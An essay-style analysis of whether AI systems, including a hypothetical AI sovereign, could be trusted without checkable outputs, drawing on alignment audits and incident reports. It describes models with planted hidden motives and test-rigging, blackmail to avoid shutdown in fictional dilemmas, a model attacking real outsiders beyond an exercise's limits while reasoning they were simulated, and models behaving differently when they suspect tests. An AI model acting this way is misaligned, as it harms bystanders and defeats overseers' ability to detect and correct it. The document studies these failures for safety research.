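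Will also reports a disagreement over human review. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes at the US Department of Agriculture, said that after staff cuts the department no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He wants continuously monitored AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wants people to stay in the loop.

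The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help process benefit claims. Its officials say AI will not replace the human processors, but a member of Congress said some employees had reported incorrect information from the technology, so those employees were evidently still checking (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The department's inspector general, whose job is to check the department, also uses a chatbot to review interview transcripts, documents and other inspection data (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that using AI in federal rulemaking could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

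None of these accounts gives the share of AI suggestions that officials change or reject. Utah's prescription pilots come closer, because the state sets targets for how often doctors must agree with the AI. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is.

A low override rate, like a low revert rate for code, may mean only that people miss the mistakes. An agency could test this by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many its staff catch.

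### What could restore the difference

A reviewer could judge each proposal by the total cut it would lead to. If the government refused to let the number of decisions people make fall more than 10 percent below the original 10,000, it would approve 11 of the 0.9 percent cuts and reject the twelfth. The starting point has to stay fixed. An annual review that rejected only losses of 10 percent or more since the previous review would allow a 9 percent loss every year, and after 20 years people would make about 15 percent of the decisions. Review against a fixed starting point restores the asymmetry as long as people can still refuse without serious harm.

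Limits set in advance are a more direct remedy, because they limit the AI's work as a whole as well as each item. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Limiting the AI's share of decisions is not enough, since that share could include the important ones. A law could instead reserve certain kinds of decisions for people, such as the final budget, judicial appointments and any change to the limits themselves.

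Oberman proves that a fixed cap on reliance also limits how much control the adviser can take from a person at any time. Wiping the adviser's influence after short sessions removes its reason to build reliance. Neither measure undoes decisions that the adviser has already steered. The adviser must also be unable to affect the cap, but Oberman notes that the people who run institutions use AI advisers too.

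Rival advisers would help against agenda control, since one of them could have warned Red and Green that plan B would lead to plan C. But *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make choices that millions of people used to make separately, and rivals with similar training may share blind spots. Even good rivals do not return any decisions to people, because ministers who always follow one of three AI advisers are still governed by AI. Rival advisers therefore improve the checks on each proposal without restoring the asymmetry.

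People also have to keep the ability to decide without AI, or they cannot enforce a limit or act on an unfavourable review. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A finance ministry might write every third budget without AI, even though the result may be worse. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* similarly argues that AI is democratically legitimate only if identifiable people stay in charge of decisions that others can contest, and if schools teach Americans to use AI without giving up their own judgement.

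The ability to work without AI will be hardest to maintain where the AI is best. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI discourages so much learning that society loses overall. General knowledge in the model has a tipping point because it lasts only if people keep making the effort to learn. A ministry with an excellent AI adviser would therefore see the least reason to practise without it, and might not discover what it had lost until it tried to refuse the AI's advice.

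## Judging a system's motives where its results cannot be checked

A ministry that can no longer refuse its AI adviser's work depends on the adviser trying to serve its interests. The third premise of the asymmetry argument is that people need other, stronger grounds for trusting what they cannot check beforehand. Evidence about what a system is trying to do might provide such grounds, because it could cover decisions nobody has thought of yet.

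### Judging the work or its maker

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Suppose some professors write a textbook on string theory, and a student wants to know whether it is accurate. In output-focused evaluation, the student examines the book, for example by reworking its calculations. In process-focused evaluation, the student examines what produced the book, such as the professors' training, earlier books and reasons for writing this one. People usually do both, and they rely more on what they know about the professors when they can't follow the calculations.

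With an AI, Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question of how the system's behaviour generalises from cases people can check to cases they can't. He would investigate this through experiments on the system's behaviour and through interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Developers might also train an AI to imitate one trusted researcher, Bob, so closely that people could rely on it wherever they would rely on Bob. Carlsmith considers it very much an open question whether this would work.

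He had AI researchers in mind, whose papers people can at least partly judge. This kind of evaluation matters more for a sovereign, which has no finished product to judge. It also seems more useful there, because the single question of whether the system wants what we would endorse bears on all of its countless future acts. Someone who knows that a thermostat is set to 20 degrees can predict when the heating will come on, even in weather the house has never had. Similarly, if people knew what a health ruler was aiming at, they could predict a good deal about its conduct in epidemics that no one has foreseen.

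### The argument from motives

A motive, in this sense, is whatever a system's choices reliably aim at across many situations. It does not require feelings. The argument for trusting a sovereign because of its motives needs four premises:

1. The system has motives, and they stay the same over time and in new roles.
2. People can find out what the motives are.
3. The motives guide what the system does in conditions unlike those in which people examined it, including once it has power.
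4. The system is competent enough for good motives to lead to acceptable results.

If all four premises hold and the motives are good, people have strong grounds to expect acceptable government without checking each act. But if each premise is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent. To be 99 percent sure of all four, people would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of each.

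The single question also depends on what "we would endorse" means, which is hard to settle. The researcher who described ARC's plans favours an AI that helps its user according to their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their future self. Such an AI would have to make the world better in the user's eventual judgement, without influencing the user to judge it favourably. The post calls distinguishing real improvement from such influence "a real technical problem". An AI governing the world would have billions of users, whose future selves may still disagree about policies such as pensions.

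### Looking for planted motives

To test whether people can discover a system's motives, researchers can plant one and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model and not to disclose this objective. A reward model is the program that scores a model's answers during training. Several teams then investigated the language model without knowing its objective.

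*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. A sovereign's developers would have its training data, but other countries might not. If a motive arises by accident, the data may also contain nothing as revealing, since no one will have written documents to instil it.

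Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Some copies were trained on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Each copy was then trained not to confess by one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses.

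With ordinary conversation alone, one of the investigator's guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI write many varied passages for the model to continue. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

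At these success rates, a clean audit is only modestly reassuring. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI has a hidden bad motive, and the audit never flags a system without one. If the audit detects 58 percent of bad motives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. If it detects 22 percent, the chance is still about 8 percent.

Some motives are much harder to find than others, so repeating the audit helps less than one would expect from the averages. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one of the models biased against AI regulation, it found the bias in only one of 16. At that rate, ten more attempts would have only about an even chance of finding it.

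These figures may overstate how well auditors would do in practice. The investigator knew there was something to find, and a program that had the answer gave it credit if any of its ten guesses was correct. A real auditor would not know which guess, if any, was right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge naturally. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now old, and better investigators should find more.

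### Reading motives inside the network

An AI might hide its motives in conversation, so people would like to read them directly from its internal activity. This sometimes helped Sheshadri and colleagues. In that same model biased against AI regulation, a tool that breaks a network's activity into recognisable concepts detected some related to regulation and criticism of governments. The investigator followed these leads and found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. But two tools that only needed to prompt the model each led to 15 successes.

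Across the benchmark, the tools that used internal activity helped mainly with the easier models. With the models trained hardest against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools than without them. One reason is that the investigator still has to interpret the clues these tools provide. In one case, a model had learned to rig its programs to pass particular tests. The tool correctly pointed to features of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

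A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that current tools of this kind do not clearly help AI investigators. It predicts that deception should be difficult to hide from a sufficiently capable investigator with varied tools. That seems a reasonable hope for models weaker than the investigator, but a sovereign would probably be among the most capable systems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help uncover planted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones.

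A motive has no obvious location in a network. The post on ARC's plans says that a single neuron can't be deceptive, because deception lies in how the parts interact. ARC's researchers want a method for detecting when a network performs well for the wrong reasons, such as to win trust it means to abuse. The post says this would solve deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims, but that nobody has even stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

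### Whether trained motives carry over

Developers can also try to give a system good motives, but then they need to know how well the training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22 percent of these cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its values, and to about 1 percent with more such examples.

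Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. One released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost stopped blackmailing people after such training, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

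Very different examples worked better. In these, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself is never tempted. These examples improved the test result as much as the largest set of dilemmas did, with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had an AI rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

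These results are some of the best evidence for the argument from motives, because training that conveyed reasons changed behaviour in situations quite unlike the training. But other findings from the same work count against the premise that a model has one stable set of motives. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and a model whose good behaviour depends on its name would not be a safe choice to govern. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under other names it fell back on expectations about AI absorbed from science fiction.

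Serious misbehaviour still occurs. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and helped with fraud.

The improvements may also not last. Kutasov and colleagues found that theirs survived further training by trial and error. Anthropic's later work on automating such repairs, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. An AI that kept learning while it governed could lose them over decades.

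### When answers and actions differ

Asking a system about its values is the simplest way to learn them, but it can fail badly, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, while describing them in its reasoning as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

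Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the decision in a simulator with no internet connection. In each replay, they added facts to the model's notes indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation.

Once the notes contained about four such facts, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But even with 16 facts in the notes, it still went ahead with the attack in every recorded run. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model ignored it in 3 of 25 runs.

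The model therefore obeyed a ban far more readily than it acted on the facts that justified one. That is a serious problem for government, where many decisions will fall outside any written rule. It also means people could have asked this model about its values, received the right answers, and learned almost nothing about what it would do.

The model may not have been lying. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over well to answering questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. In that case, its dispositions differed between the two, and people would have to ask about its motives separately for each kind of situation. There would then be much less hope of replacing countless questions with one.

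The researchers also found signs of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real. Every invalid argument they saw supported the conclusion that it was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them.

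The problem appeared in more than one model. The researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider. They also examined each model's reasoning in the runs where it held back.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
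| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same perfect record, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly judged that an attack would not work, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if attacking were easy. A government that gave an AI power would remove many of the obstacles to an attack.

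All this evidence comes from exercises in which breaking into computers is the assigned task, and a model might draw the line better when running a hospital. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their choices.

### When a model suspects a test

The newer Anthropic models in the table attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models have better motives or are better at recognising tests.

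A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Similarly, someone who finds a wallet may wonder whether a hidden-camera show planted it, but still return it for other reasons. Suspicion spoils a test only if it affects what the model does and is less common or weaker in real use.

Suspicion of being tested can also distort results in either direction. In the replays of the July incident, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. But a model that thinks everyone around it is simulated may behave worse than it would towards real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in reality.

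Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said this when dealing with real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when an AI suspects a test. The AI may be behaving well only because someone might be watching, and it would lose that reason once it controlled the army and the courts. Tests of motives are therefore more useful for ruling out an AI as a government than for approving one.

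### How people trust judges and trustees

People already depend on officials whose decisions they can't check. Few litigants know enough law to tell whether a judge has decided correctly, and a child can't audit the trustee who manages her inheritance. People have several reasons to trust judges and trustees, but only some of them would apply to an AI.

Judges usually have long careers before they reach a high court, and they publish reasons that other lawyers can criticise. An AI's record can be far longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found four such incidents and no others as severe, a rate of fewer than one per 100 million transcripts. But an automatic first pass had flagged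 only about 2 percent of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and without access a model had no outside system to break into. Mythos 5 did have access in the exercise run by UK AISI, and it went beyond its limits in about one run in five. A record is good evidence about motives only if the system faced temptations and people would have noticed misconduct. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to catch AI agents misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

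The record also belongs to a particular version. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60 percent of the simulated exercises, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent. The change was welcome, but it shows that one version's record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. This is less of a problem with a human judge, who remains the same person from one decade to the next.

People also understand judges because judges are human too. They know that money, fear, tiredness and family loyalty can distort a person's judgement, and they have rules against judges hearing their relatives' cases. Humans condemn things they later do, as Mythos 5 did, but long experience has taught people when to expect this. An AI trained on human writing may resemble us in some ways, but nobody yet knows which temptations affect it.

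Researchers can partly make up for this with experiments that would be impossible on a person, such as a candidate for judge. They can put an AI back in the same situation hundreds of times, change one fact, and see whether its decision changes. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to discover the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions.

Even a dishonest trustee has an incentive not to steal, because he can be sued or imprisoned. The threat of prison does not deter an AI. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but this works by shaping the AI's motives, whereas the threat of prison restrains people whose motives are already bad. A task-limited AI might behave well to avoid being replaced, if it cares about that, but no one could punish or replace a sovereign AI that controlled everything.

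Removal is also a safeguard with an AI, as long as people can still dismiss it. A court can replace a trustee, and a higher court can overturn a judge's decision. Judges appointed for life are very hard to remove, which makes them the closest human parallel to a permanent AI ruler. But societies don't rely on these judges' good character alone; they also limit their powers. Judges decide only the cases that others bring, depend on other officials to enforce their rulings, and don't control the treasury or the army.

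### Good motives and bad mistakes

Even a ruler with perfect motives can do terrible harm by mistake. The doctors who prescribed flecainide to heart attack survivors wanted their patients to live, but the drug made them more likely to die. If an AI has a 99 percent chance of having good motives and, given good motives, a 90 percent chance of avoiding disastrous mistakes, the chance of both is about 89 percent. Better evidence about its motives could raise this figure only to 90 percent.

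Defenders of the argument can reply that good motives make mistakes less dangerous. The researchers who ran the flecainide trial wanted patients to live too, which is why they counted deaths and stopped. An AI that cared about people would look for its own errors, move slowly where it was unsure, and want others to be able to correct it. This reply is strong for mistakes the AI knows it might be making, but weaker where the AI is confident and wrong, as most doctors were about extra heartbeats before the trial.

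Mythos 5's invalid arguments also suggest that motives and mistakes are harder to separate than this calculation assumes. The model's errors were factual, but they all favoured finishing the task. An AI might sincerely want people to flourish and also be strongly disposed to complete its projects. It could then misread evidence that a project was hurting people, and an audit of its intentions alone would miss the danger.

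People would therefore need separate evidence of competence. They can get some from bounded tasks, such as making medical diagnoses that turn out to be right, but no such task tests the ability to foresee how a whole society will respond to twenty years of new laws.

### Motives in a task-limited AI

A second objection is that a task-limited AI also needs trustworthy motives once its outputs are too hard to check. If experts can't tell a good epidemic plan from one with a well-hidden flaw, being allowed to reject the plan protects them very little.

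How much evidence about motives people need depends on how good their check is. Let p be the chance that an AI would try to pass off a harmful output as a good one, and f the chance that the checker accepts it. The chance of harm is then pf. To keep this no higher than some level R, people need

p ≤ R / f.

The next table uses invented false acceptance rates, with R set at 1 in 10,000.

| Work | False acceptance rate f | Highest acceptable p |
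|---|---|---|
| A theorem checked by Lean | 1 in a billion | Any |
| A data analysis reviewed with AI critics | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| A long-term plan judged by experts | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| A sovereign's conduct, with no check | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

The plan needs almost as strong a guarantee as the sovereign, and both need a far stronger one than the theorem. The objection therefore changes where the asymmetry lies. It is mainly between work that people can check and work that they can't, and a task-limited AI can do either kind.

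A sovereign AI and a task-limited AI still differ in two ways. A sovereign's failure could do far more harm than one bad plan, so people should set R lower for a sovereign. People also need to know less about a task-limited AI's motives. They need to know that it is honestly trying to produce a good epidemic plan, but they can decide for themselves how much schooling children should lose. With a sovereign, they would have to know that they could accept its view of such matters.

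Repeated tasks can worsen or improve the position of a task-limited AI. Suppose it submits ten harmful plans, and experts have an independent 50 percent chance of catching each one. If the experts only reject the plans they catch, the probability that at least one gets through is 99.9 percent. If people stop using the AI the first time they catch it, the probability stays at 50 percent, because its first plan has to get through. This safeguard works only if people recognise a harmful plan as sabotage and don't excuse it as an honest mistake.

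People who can't establish a task-limited AI's motives can still use it for theorems and other work they can check well, and write the epidemic plan themselves. They would not have that choice under a sovereign AI.
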